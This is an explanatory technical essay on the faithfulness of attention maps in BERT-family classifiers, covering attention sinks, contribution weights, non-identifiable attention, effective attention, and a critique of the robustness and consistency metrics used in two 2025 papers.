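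However, some sinks do influence the model. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image models in which, as in BERT, every position can attend to every other. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these vectors to zero changed little. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and sent the same content to many positions. Removing that content changed the model's final vectors. The two kinds look the same on an attention map, so telling them apart requires looking at the value vectors.

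Sinks also affect maps of fine-tuned classifiers. Clark and colleagues found that the last-layer [CLS] row in pre-trained BERT is about as even as equal weights on 49 tokens. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks and found that the separator was one of the two token types with the most attention in that row for four of the five tasks. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also reports that separators and [CLS] both get a lot of attention after fine-tuning, depending on the task.

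Leaving separators off the attention map does not solve the problem, because doing so hides how inactive a head was and usually leaves in punctuation that serves as a sink.

### Direction and contribution weights

The norm-based measure still leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, so each can have a high score while together they add nothing. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by asking how far each weighted value vector points the same way as the output:

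$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and $o_i$ is the output of the head or of all heads together. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all source tokens sum to 1, but a single contribution can be negative or larger than 1.

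If the value vectors in the earlier example have already been multiplied by the output matrix, the output is (0.248, 0.336), with a length of 0.418.

| Source token | Weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| dull | 0.1 | 11.97 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| film | 0.1 | 2.39 | −0.59 | −0.14 |

"Dull" contributes more than the whole output because the other two tokens reduce it. The separator has 80% of the attention weight but reduces the output only slightly.

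Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure by removing tokens. They scored the tokens in every layer and head, set the value vectors of the highest-scoring ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the scores are good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should make predictions much worse, while removing the lowest-scoring ones should have little effect. They compared raw attention, attention multiplied by length, a version that also divides by the length of the output, and contribution weights. Raw attention did worst and contribution weights did best. Adding direction brought the largest improvement.

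All four models in these tests (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) were decoders, which generate text and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. None was a BERT-family model, so although the formula applies to BERT, its advantage there has not been tested. The tests also removed vectors inside the network, so they do not establish the effect of deleting a word from the text.

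The main tests did not remove the sink tokens, because removing them does so much damage. When a supplementary test allowed their removal, taking out the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Cirone count this against attention, because it ranked meaningless tokens as the most important. But by the test's own rule, heavy damage means that the removed tokens mattered. The poor result for raw attention therefore applies only to ordinary tokens, though these are the ones people want a map to rank.

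The collapse fits their other main claim, that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. When the researchers gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse, although this should have made little difference if the vector had no function. They suggest that many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted contribution in a shared direction, and that the sink cancels it.

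In this model, the first token has an effect, but its weight is a poor guide to the size of that effect. The weight alone accounted for only 8% of the variation in the first token's contributions, compared with 45% for later tokens. In LLaMA-1B, the first token received 63% of the attention on average and made 24% of the contribution. Cunningham and Cirone give 71% and 14% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but they list the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

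### How far words mix

Value vectors and directions describe what a head takes from a position. An attention map labels that position with a word, but the word describes the position's vector less accurately with every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in pre-trained BERT-base on 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position reacts to a tiny change in each input token, and converted the results for each vector into shares that sum to 1.

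| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Attention in the last layer applies to the vectors that leave layer 11, where the median share from a token's own input is between 10.7% and 14.4%. When a last-layer map highlights "film", most of that word's vector therefore typically depends on other tokens. In every layer, the nearest neighbours supplied the most context on average, although distant words contributed relatively more in later layers. A last-layer highlight may therefore fall in the right phrase even if it marks the wrong word.

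A share of 10.7% is small, but it is about six times an even share among 58 tokens. Brunner and colleagues also found that a position's own word usually remains recognisable. They trained a linear transformation to convert last-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest token in the same text. This identified the right token 93% of the time.

The two findings are compatible, because a vector can hold enough information to identify "film" and still consist mostly of context. Neither shows which part a particular head uses. A head reduces the vector's 768 entries to a value vector of 64, which may carry information about the word, its neighbours or both.

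The shares are also limited as evidence because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from how much information a vector holds about a word, and because they come from a model without fine-tuning. Still, they are a problem for methods that average attention over all layers. Rollout is meant to trace the mixing, but it uses only attention weights.

### Different weights with the same output

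In the first layer, each position still represents its own token, but even there different weights may produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have value vectors with a single entry: 1 for "truly", 2 for "dull" and 3 for "film". With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the head's output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3, which is also 2. "Dull" has gone from the highest weight to the lowest, but the head passes the same output to the rest of the network.

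Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible in BERT whenever a text is long enough. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in the weight on token *j*, for one receiving token in one head. The new weights give the same output and still sum to 1 if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

A value vector in BERT-base has 64 entries, so the first condition consists of 64 equations, and the second adds one more. The unknowns are the *n* changes, one for each token. Linear equations that all equal zero have a nonzero solution whenever there are more unknowns than equations, which here means more than 65 tokens.

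The new weights must not be negative either. Every original weight is above zero, so multiplying all the changes by a small enough positive number keeps the new weights positive. Any smaller positive number also works, so there are infinitely many alternatives. The changes can vary in more independent directions as the text gets longer, with at least 63 for a text of 128 tokens and at least 447 for one of 512.

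These alternatives leave the prediction exactly as it was, whereas the ones Jain and Wallace found by search only had to leave it almost unchanged. But the proof takes the value vectors as given and does not consider how the head computes its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can produce only the weights its queries and keys allow. Each query and key also has 64 entries, which restricts the possible attention matrices for longer texts.

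To test how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. None of these matrices could have come from queries and keys of the size the model used. This makes the proof less important in practice, although a random sample cannot rule out that some alternatives are possible. They still consider attention weights prone to non-uniqueness.

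The proof undermines the inference that a head's output required a large weight on "dull", although the model does compute a definite set of weights for the text. This matters little for short texts, because a text of up to 64 tokens normally has only one set of weights that gives the output.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cancels out. They split each row of weights into two parts at right angles to each other. One part gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors, so the other part, which they call effective attention, produces the whole output. All sets of weights with the same output have the same effective attention.

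In the example with three tokens, effective attention must be a multiple of the values (1, 2, 3). The multiple that gives an output of 2 is 1/7.

| | truly | dull | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Original weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Alternative weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The top word is now "film". Effective attention weights do not sum to 1, and in other cases they can be negative or larger than 1, so they cannot be read as shares.

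Sun and Marasović tested effective attention on BERT-base models fine-tuned for five tasks. They used an automatic classifier to sort attention matrices by visual pattern, including vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to separators and similar tokens. The proportion of matrices with vertical stripes fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 5.1% with effective attention on a question-answering task, and from 31.8% to 13.0% on a paraphrase task. These are rough estimates because the classifier was trained on ordinary attention matrices, which contain no negative numbers, while effective attention matrices can.

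After the correction, separators became less prominent in the last-layer [CLS] row, and nouns, verbs and pronouns became more prominent, on most tasks. The exception was SST-2, the only sentiment task of the five and the closest to the film-review example. Its texts are single sentences, and short texts leave the correction little or nothing to remove. Attention to [CLS] did not shrink on any task, which differs from the result of Kobayashi and colleagues' correction, where [CLS] as well as separators made small contributions.

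A more basic weakness of effective attention as a score for words is that it need not match what each word contributed. It is the smallest set of numbers that gives the output, and the part it removes adds up to zero only across all tokens together. In the example, the weight on "dull" falls from 0.60 to 0.29, but taking that 0.31 away from "dull" alone would change the output from 2 to about 1.4. Effective attention is also slower to compute, since each of the 144 heads needs its own matrix decomposition for every text.

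Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a variant called efficient attention, which always sums to 1. In their experiments, different weights that gave the same prediction had the same efficient attention, and swapping in another efficient attention changed the prediction. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would let people read its values as shares again. The three tokens above are a counterexample, because original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give efficient attention of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

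## Testing the map under small changes to the text

People can also test an attention map without looking inside the network, by editing the text slightly and drawing the map again. If a classifier labels both "a truly dull film" and "a truly dull movie" negative with equal confidence, it probably based both predictions on the same evidence. A map that highlights "dull" in one text and "a" in the other would then be wrong about at least one of them. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) require faithful explanations to be similar for similar texts with the same prediction.

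Attention maps had the best robustness scores of any method in the two 2025 papers that call them AMV. But those scores are averages of very small numbers, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

### The two 2025 papers

Mersha and colleagues published the first paper in January 2025. They added a linear classification layer to five BERT-family models (TinyBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge), which by their count range from 14.5 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for two tasks. The first was to classify 50,000 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and the second was to classify 31,016 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For both tasks, they used 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing.

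The January paper covers six explanation methods, which are AMV, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, and two that rely on gradients, InputXGradient and Grad-CAM. InputXGradient multiplies each gradient by its input. Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, uses gradients to weight a layer's internal vectors. In March, Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) replaced these two with integrated gradients in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics* and kept the models, the datasets and the other four methods.

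Both papers score each method on four criteria. Robustness measures how much the word scores change when someone edits the text. Human-reasoning agreement compares the top-scoring words with the words people chose, contrastivity compares the explanations of different classes, and consistency compares models trained with different seeds.

The two papers report identical robustness figures for AMV, LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation on every model and dataset, including one SHAP score given to five decimal places where the others have four. The March paper is therefore not an independent replication. Mersha and colleagues used 100 texts from each dataset for the comparison with people, but they do not state how many texts the robustness scores come from.

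### How the robustness score works

To compute the score, Mersha and colleagues edit a text, run the explanation method again and compare each word's new score with its old one. The edits they mention include masking words, removing them and replacing them with synonyms, and the targets can be words with high or low scores. Let $x_k$ be the score of word *k* before the edit and $x'_k$ its score afterwards. The change is

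$$d_k = |x_k - r_k\,x'_k|$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if the word appears in both versions of the text and 0 if it does not. The mean of these changes over the *K* words in the explanation is the result for one text. The robustness score is the mean of those results over all texts.

Suppose someone replaces "film" with "movie" in "a truly dull film", and the attention scores change as follows.

| Word | Score before | Score after | Change |
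|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| truly | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.20 | (gone) | 0.20 |
| movie | (absent) | 0.30 | not counted |

The changes add up to 0.40, and dividing by the four original words gives 0.10.

Mersha and colleagues write that the factor $r_k$ restricts the comparison to words found in both versions. But "film" is missing from the new version, and the formula subtracts zero from its old score, so the whole 0.20 counts as change. Leaving "film" out would give 0.067, and pairing it with "movie" would give 0.075. They don't specify which of these they computed, and the difference matters most in short texts.

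They measured differences in score instead of comparing the top words because words at the same rank may have similar scores. This concern is reasonable, since two words with nearly equal scores can trade places after a trivial edit. However, a difference in score depends on the scale of the scores.

### The results, and which direction is good

A lower robustness score is better, despite the name, so a "very low robustness score" means the map is stable. The table gives each method's lowest and highest scores across the five models.

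| Method | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| AMV | 0.0020–0.0073 | 0.0014–0.0051 |
| LIME | 0.0056–0.0092 | 0.0043–0.0068 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0161–0.0367 | 0.0123–0.0291 |
| SHAP | 0.0356–0.2139 | 0.0258–0.1965 |
| InputXGradient | 0.1108–0.3012 | 0.0953–0.2958 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2108–0.4411 | 0.0929–0.4388 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.3214–0.9124 | 0.3392–0.8215 |

AMV has the lowest score on every model and both datasets, though its lead over LIME is sometimes small. On reviews with BERT-large, AMV scores 0.0056 and LIME 0.0061. Mersha and colleagues recommend AMV for applications where stability and reliability matter most. They describe its explanations as highly stable "regardless of model complexity", but its scores rise steadily with model size and are about 3.6 times as high for DeBERTa-xlarge as for TinyBERT.

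### The largest change that was possible

An average change of 0.0073 looks negligible, but the weights in a long text are just as small. Suppose that the attention weights in each map sum to 1 over the words shown. The changes can then add up to at most 2, because the old weights can lose no more than 1 in total and the new ones can gain no more than 1:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|x_k - x'_k| \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K} x'_k\right) = \frac{2}{K}$$

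A map reaches this limit only if all the attention leaves the words that had it and goes to words that had none.

The IMDB reviews that Jain and Wallace used in 2019 averaged 179 tokens. For a review of that length, the worst possible score is 2/179, or about 0.011, even if the edit completely rearranges the attention map. For a 15-word tweet, the limit is about 0.13.

Dividing a robustness score by the limit gives the share of the attention that moved to different words. The table does this for AMV.

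| Model | Review score | Share moved, 179 words | Tweet score | Share moved, 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.0020 | 18% | 0.0014 | 1% |
| BERT-base | 0.0023 | 21% | 0.0019 | 1% |
| BERT-large | 0.0056 | 50% | 0.0032 | 2% |
| XLM-R large | 0.0058 | 52% | 0.0041 | 3% |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.0073 | 65% | 0.0051 | 4% |

On this assumption, a small edit to a review moved half the attention in BERT-large and nearly two thirds in DeBERTa-xlarge. The average weight in a 179-word review is 0.0056, so the average change in BERT-large was as big as the average weight. The tweet scores, by contrast, indicate that attention moved only slightly.

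The review scores are therefore compatible with large rearrangements, but they could also have arisen without them. Half the attention could move in tiny amounts among a hundred unimportant words while the word with the most attention stays the same. The percentages are also rough because review lengths vary and the limit is higher for shorter reviews.

A bigger uncertainty is whether AMV's weights sum to 1 over the words shown. Mersha and colleagues do not say, and their figures give some reason to doubt it. If the weights did sum to 1, the average weight of a word would be about 12 times as high in a 15-word tweet as in a 179-word review. Edits that moved the same share of attention in both would then make the tweet scores about 12 times as high, but the tweet scores are lower.

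The missing-word rule is also hard to reconcile with the reported scores. Replacing one word of average weight (0.067) in a 15-word tweet adds 0.067 / 15, or 0.0044, under the printed formula. AMV's entire tweet score is lower than this for four of the five models. The edits may have affected words with little attention, the code may have skipped missing words, or separators may have held much of the weight, leaving less for the words.

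Other conventions would change the limit. If the words together held only 40% of the attention, the limit for a 179-word review would be about 0.0045, and three of AMV's five review scores would be impossible. With min–max scaling, each word's score could change by as much as 1 in a text of any length, so 0.0073 would be a small change. The limit also depends on *K*. If a map shows only its ten highest-weighted words, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1, the limit is 0.2. It is unclear from the published description which of these cases applies, so the review scores cannot establish that attention maps of long texts are stable.

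### Methods on different scales

The same arithmetic undermines the comparison between methods. Relevance propagation had a robustness score of 0.9124 on reviews with DeBERTa-xlarge. In a 179-word review, an average change of that size adds up to about 163. If the relevance scores were shares of 1, the total change could not exceed 2, and even the method's best robustness score on reviews, 0.3214, would be impossible in any text of more than six words. The relevance scores must therefore be on a much larger scale than attention weights, and the robustness score doesn't show whether a change of 0.9 is large or small relative to them.

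SHAP has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its best review score would add up to more than 6 over 179 words. The wide gap between AMV and these methods may reflect fragile explanations, large units or both. Seth and Sankarapu (*Bridging the Gap in XAI*, 2025) warn that scores for explanation methods often depend on settings that few researchers examine, such as normalisation and the choice of similarity measure, and that people can manipulate results through these settings, intentionally or not.

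LIME's scores are closer to AMV's, but LIME has a different disadvantage. It alters copies of a text at random, so two runs on the same unedited text can give different explanations. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) cites earlier work on this sampling noise, and Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, note that it can be substantial. A fine-tuned BERT model in normal use always computes the same attention weights for the same text. Some of AMV's advantage over LIME may therefore come from LIME's sampling noise rather than from the edits. Researchers could check this by running each method twice on unedited texts and reporting the difference as a baseline.

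### Stability without information

A map that gives every word the same score would do extremely well on this test, although it contains no information about the model. In a 179-word review, each word would score 1/179, and deleting one word would raise the others to 1/178. By the printed formula, which counts the deleted word in full, the average change would be 2/179², or about 0.00006. That is about 30 times better than AMV's best review score.

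A map can be stable because it tracks something constant in the model, or because it barely responds to the model at all. Scoring words by their length, for example, would give a stable map. Attention tends somewhat toward the second case, because the last-layer [CLS] row that Clark and colleagues measured is fairly even, and an even map has little room to change. Averaging over heads smooths it further. Ivankay and colleagues tested BERT's heads separately because they expected the effects to average out across heads.

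Stability can even be a fault. If an edit replaces "dull" with "bright" and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the model has used different evidence, so a faithful map might well have to change. A map that stayed the same would miss this difference but still get an excellent robustness score. Mersha and colleagues include edits to high-scoring words, which are the most likely to affect the prediction if the explanation is accurate, but they do not report whether the predicted label stayed the same.

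Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, address part of this problem by combining two measures. They use SHAP to explain BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on original and paraphrased sentences. One measure is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of texts with the same label. The other is the drop in the model's confidence when the five words with the largest SHAP scores are masked. If every map gave all words equal scores, the cosine similarity would be perfect, but there would be no top five words to mask.

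Sakib and colleagues' stability measure compares all pairs of texts with the same label, even when their explanations ought to differ. For example, one review may be negative because of the acting and another because of the plot. They also acknowledge that the measure picks up noise from SHAP as well as changes in the model.

### Better measures of change

The simplest repair is to divide the total change by the total size of the scores:

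$$\frac{\sum_k |x_k - x'_k|}{\sum_k |x_k| + \sum_k |x'_k|}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 for a text of any length and does not depend on the scale of the scores. For weights that sum to 1, it is the share of attention that moved. In the example sentence, pairing "film" with "movie" gives a total change of 0.30 and a result of 0.30 / 2, or 15%. Jain and Wallace compared two sets of attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also has a fixed upper limit (about 0.69) and is zero for identical weights.

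Rank correlation also ignores scale. In the example, "film" ranked below "truly" but its replacement, "movie", ranks above it, so Kendall's tau is 0.67. If a map gives every token the same score, rank correlation is undefined because there is no order to compare, so an uninformative map cannot get a perfect score.

Overlap of the top words is the measure closest to how people use a map, since they mostly look at the strongest highlights. In the example, the top word stays the same but the second changes, so the overlap of the top two words is 50%. Two random selections of half the words in a text also overlap by 50% on average, so a 60% overlap on the top half is a weak result.

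Burger and colleagues show that how similar two explanations appear can depend heavily on the measure used to compare them. They used LIME to explain a classifier's prediction for a patient's description of heartburn, then changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remained the top word, while "eat" and "choking" swapped second and fourth place. The similarity of the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across eight measures.

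| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Overlap of the word lists, weighted | 0.90 |
| Overlap of the word lists, unweighted | 0.72 |
| Rank-biased overlap, which favours the top words | 0.69 or 0.74, depending on a setting |
| Spearman's footrule, which adds up shifts in rank | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau, weighted | 0.48 |
| Kendall's tau, unweighted | 0.10 |

The lowest figure comes from a measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau, but their printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. This is much harsher than comparing pairs of words, as Kendall's tau does, because one new word near the top can shift every word below it. Burger and colleagues conclude that some measures are so sensitive that they exaggerate how unstable explanations are.

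A fair test must also account for the size of the edit. In a second paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text's meaning, which they estimate with a separate language model. They search for the edit that makes this ratio largest while the predicted class stays the same. A large ratio means the explanation is fragile. In one example with a large ratio, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The model remained at least 95% confident in the same label, but the word scores for the two sentences had a correlation of −0.05.

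Researchers should check that an edit leaves the model's predicted probability close to its old value, not only that the label stays the same. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, give an example in which "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model labels both versions negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. The edit has clearly affected the model, so some change in the explanation is appropriate.

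### What other studies found when they edited texts

Sinha and colleagues tested integrated gradients and LIME on three BERT-family models by replacing words with others close in meaning, starting with the words that mattered most to the prediction. They kept only edits that left the label unchanged. From these, they chose the edits that disrupted the explanation most and compared them with edits chosen at random. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the old and new explanations for DistilBERT on sentences from film reviews.

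| Words replaced | Integrated gradients: most disruptive | Random | LIME: most disruptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The results for random edits are a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody is trying to mislead the reader. The explanations still changed noticeably when random edits altered up to a tenth of the words. For integrated gradients, the overlap in the top half of the words fell from 0.81 to 0.62 as the random edits grew larger, and from 0.77 to 0.60 with the most disruptive edits. The corresponding figures for LIME are unusable because the table repeats the LIME correlations exactly in their place.

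They also tested a BERT model trained to resist attacks on its predictions. With integrated gradients, its correlations were even lower, falling from 0.53 for the smallest edits to 0.14 for the largest. A model that resists such attacks can evidently still have unstable explanations. It is unclear whether this training made the explanations worse, because they did not report the same test on an ordinary BERT model.

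Later studies disagree about whether such attacks exaggerate the problem. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* argues that the design used by Sinha and colleagues may underestimate LIME's stability, and points to a search that preferentially edits unimportant words. This correction is sensible because replacing the most important word is bound to disturb the explanation. But Ivankay and colleagues found that a stronger search raised their estimate of fragility by 30% to 150% for almost all combinations of model and method. Their search used a language model to find replacements that fit the sentence, whereas an earlier attack had produced text such as "newspaper the delete key".

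The quality of the edits is a recurring problem. In Burger and colleagues' article, changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first in a LIME explanation and raised its score from 0.04 to 3.04, but the new sentence is hardly English. In an example from *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, the replacements turned "rumsfeld" into "clinton" in a news story. The label stayed the same and the correlation between the explanations fell to −0.07, but naming a different politician is not a small change in meaning.

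Unlike the examples above, the tests by Ivankay and colleagues included attention. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, XLNet, across five datasets. Their attack first finds the words that affect the explanation most when hidden. It then replaces each in turn with whichever of up to 15 synonyms changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. Every combination of model and explanation method was vulnerable, but attention in the transformer models seemed more robust than the alternatives. They compared explanations using correlations and top-word overlap, so differences in scale cannot account for this. This result is better evidence for the relative stability of attention than the 2025 robustness scores are.

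Their results also depend on the layer. When they attacked each of BERT's 144 heads separately, replacing up to 20% of the words, weights in later layers tended to change more than weights in earlier ones. Heads within the same layer were about equally robust. Many maps use last-layer attention, so they rely on one of the less stable layers. A stability result for one way of building a map may not hold for another.

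*SEAT* (2022) reports that ordinary attention in a BERT model trained on IMDB reviews is unstable under small changes, and proposes a training method that makes it more stable. In one of its examples, a slight shift in the input vectors visibly changed the attention weights and also made the model choose the wrong class with high probability. The change in the weights may therefore have correctly reflected a change in the model's behavior.

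## Testing the map across retrained models

A developer can also keep the same text and change the model. Fine-tuning involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024), the seed sets the starting values of the classification layer, the order of the training texts, and which neurons the software switches off at random during training to limit overfitting. Two developers who fine-tune BERT on the same reviews with different seeds therefore get different classifiers, often with similar accuracy. If both classifiers label "a truly dull film" negative, but the map highlights "dull" in one and "film" in the other, the highlight depends partly on chance.

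An attention map can get a perfect consistency score even if it highlights different words after every retraining, so AMV's score of 0.9999 in the two 2025 papers doesn't show that attention maps avoid this problem.

### How the consistency score works

Mersha and colleagues start with two models that have the same architecture but different seeds. For each text $x_i$ they calculate two distances:

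1. They average each model's attention weights over all layers and measure how far apart the two averages are. This is the attention distance, $D_A(x_i)$.
2. They run the explanation method on both models and measure how far apart the two sets of word scores are. This is the explanation distance, $D_E(x_i)$.

With *N* texts, the result is two lists of *N* distances. The consistency score is Spearman's rank correlation between the lists:

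$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\left(\{D_A(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},\ \{D_E(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

The score is high when the texts with the largest attention distances also have the largest explanation distances. Since a rank correlation ignores the size of the distances, the score does not show whether the explanations changed a little or a lot.

In the March paper, Mersha and colleagues renamed the score "Consistency (Attention Reasoning)" and described it as a test of alignment with the model's internal attention patterns, which is a better description of the calculation than "consistency".

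### A perfect score with different maps

Suppose two retrained models, A and B, process five texts of three words each. The table gives each word's attention weight, in order. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

| Text | Weights in A | Weights in B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly dull film | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.99 |
| very funny script | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.79 |
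| weak second half | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.71 |
| lovely old songs | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.65 |
| badly acted scenes | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.57 |

The models disagree about the top word in all five texts, and on average 54% of the attention is on different words. But if the explanation is the attention map itself, the explanation distances are the same five numbers as the attention distances. Every text has the same rank in both lists, so the rank differences $d_i$ are all zero:

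$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 0}{5 \times 24} = 1$$

Suppose another method gives almost the same explanation in both models, with distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in the order of the table. These distances rise where the attention distances fall, so this stable method gets the worst possible score, −1, while the unstable map gets the best.

### Where 0.9999 comes from

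AMV's explanation scores are attention weights, so for all five models and both datasets, the calculation correlates differences in attention with differences in attention. If AMV averages over layers in the same way as the measure it is compared against, the two lists are identical and the score has to be 1 regardless of the models. Rounding down, or a small difference in how the code handles special tokens, could explain why the score is 0.9999 instead.

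The recipe for AMV isn't specified, but it is probably this average over layers or something very close to it. A map of last-layer attention would probably rank the texts somewhat differently, by an amount that varied between models. It would therefore be unlikely to give the same score to four decimal places for both TinyBERT and DeBERTa-xlarge, on both tweets and long reviews. LIME's scores, by comparison, range from 0.7568 to 0.9895.

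The five texts show that a score of 0.9999 does not justify Mersha and colleagues' interpretation that AMV is "providing identical explanations across all instances and models". Identical explanations could not produce this score, because if both models had the same map for every text, every distance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. The calculation also compares only models with the same architecture, so it cannot show that TinyBERT and DeBERTa highlight the same words.

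### What the score means for other methods

Other methods score high to the extent that they follow attention. Calling this "consistency" assumes that attention shows how a model reasons, which is the point in dispute. Suppose two retrained models give "dull" the same attention weight, but the word's value vector pushes strongly towards a negative label in only one of them. A faithful method should explain the two models differently, which could lower its score.

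In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) use an earlier score that avoids comparing attention with itself. It correlates the distances between models' explanations with the distances between the models' activations (the outputs of their neurons). They did not test any attention-based method. They included untrained models with random weights so that some pairs of models would be very different. Mersha and colleagues cite this work and mention randomly initialised weights, but do not report separate results for untrained models.

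Text length may also inflate the scores. On film reviews, every method except Grad-CAM scored between 0.88 and 0.9999. Suppose the yardstick has one attention weight per word and retraining changes each weight by half the average weight. The Euclidean distance for a text of *n* words is then 0.5/√*n*, or 0.16 for 10 words and 0.05 for 100. Any method whose word scores also shrink in longer texts would rank the texts in much the same order, even if its word scores were unrelated to attention. Tweets vary less in length, and methods with positive scores, apart from AMV, generally scored lower on them, which is consistent with a length effect but does not prove one.

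Grad-CAM scored between −0.96 and −0.97 on reviews, and between −0.83 and −0.93 on tweets. A score of −0.97 means that Grad-CAM's explanations almost always differed less on texts where attention differed more. Mersha and colleagues read these scores as "significant inconsistency", but explanations unrelated to attention would score about zero.

A likely cause is that the code used a similarity where it needed a distance, though this is an inference and the papers do not report it. Mersha and colleagues list cosine similarity as a possible distance measure, but it rises as two maps become more alike, while Euclidean distance falls. Using one for the explanations and the other for attention would reverse the sign. Without their minus signs, Grad-CAM's scores would be similar to those of the other methods and, like most of them, would rise with model size. Text length could also be the cause.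 If the software scales each Grad-CAM map so that its top word scores 1, the Grad-CAM distances may grow with text length while the attention distances shrink. The March paper does not help settle this because it leaves out Grad-CAM.

### A direct test

To find out whether a map depends on the seed, researchers need to compare the maps themselves:

1. Fine-tune the same pre-trained model with ten or more seeds and report the accuracy of each.
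2. Select texts that all the models label the same way, and check that their probabilities are also close.
3. Make the maps with one stated recipe, and compare them using rank correlation or the overlap of the top words.
4. Repeat the comparison between trained models and models with randomised weights.

The last step is to compare the trained models' maps with an untrained model's map as a control. Maps from two trained models may agree for reasons unrelated to what the models learned, such as a tendency to give commas little weight or to favour the start of a text. If a trained model's map is as similar to the untrained model's map as to another trained model's, agreement between seeds is not evidence that the map reflects learning.

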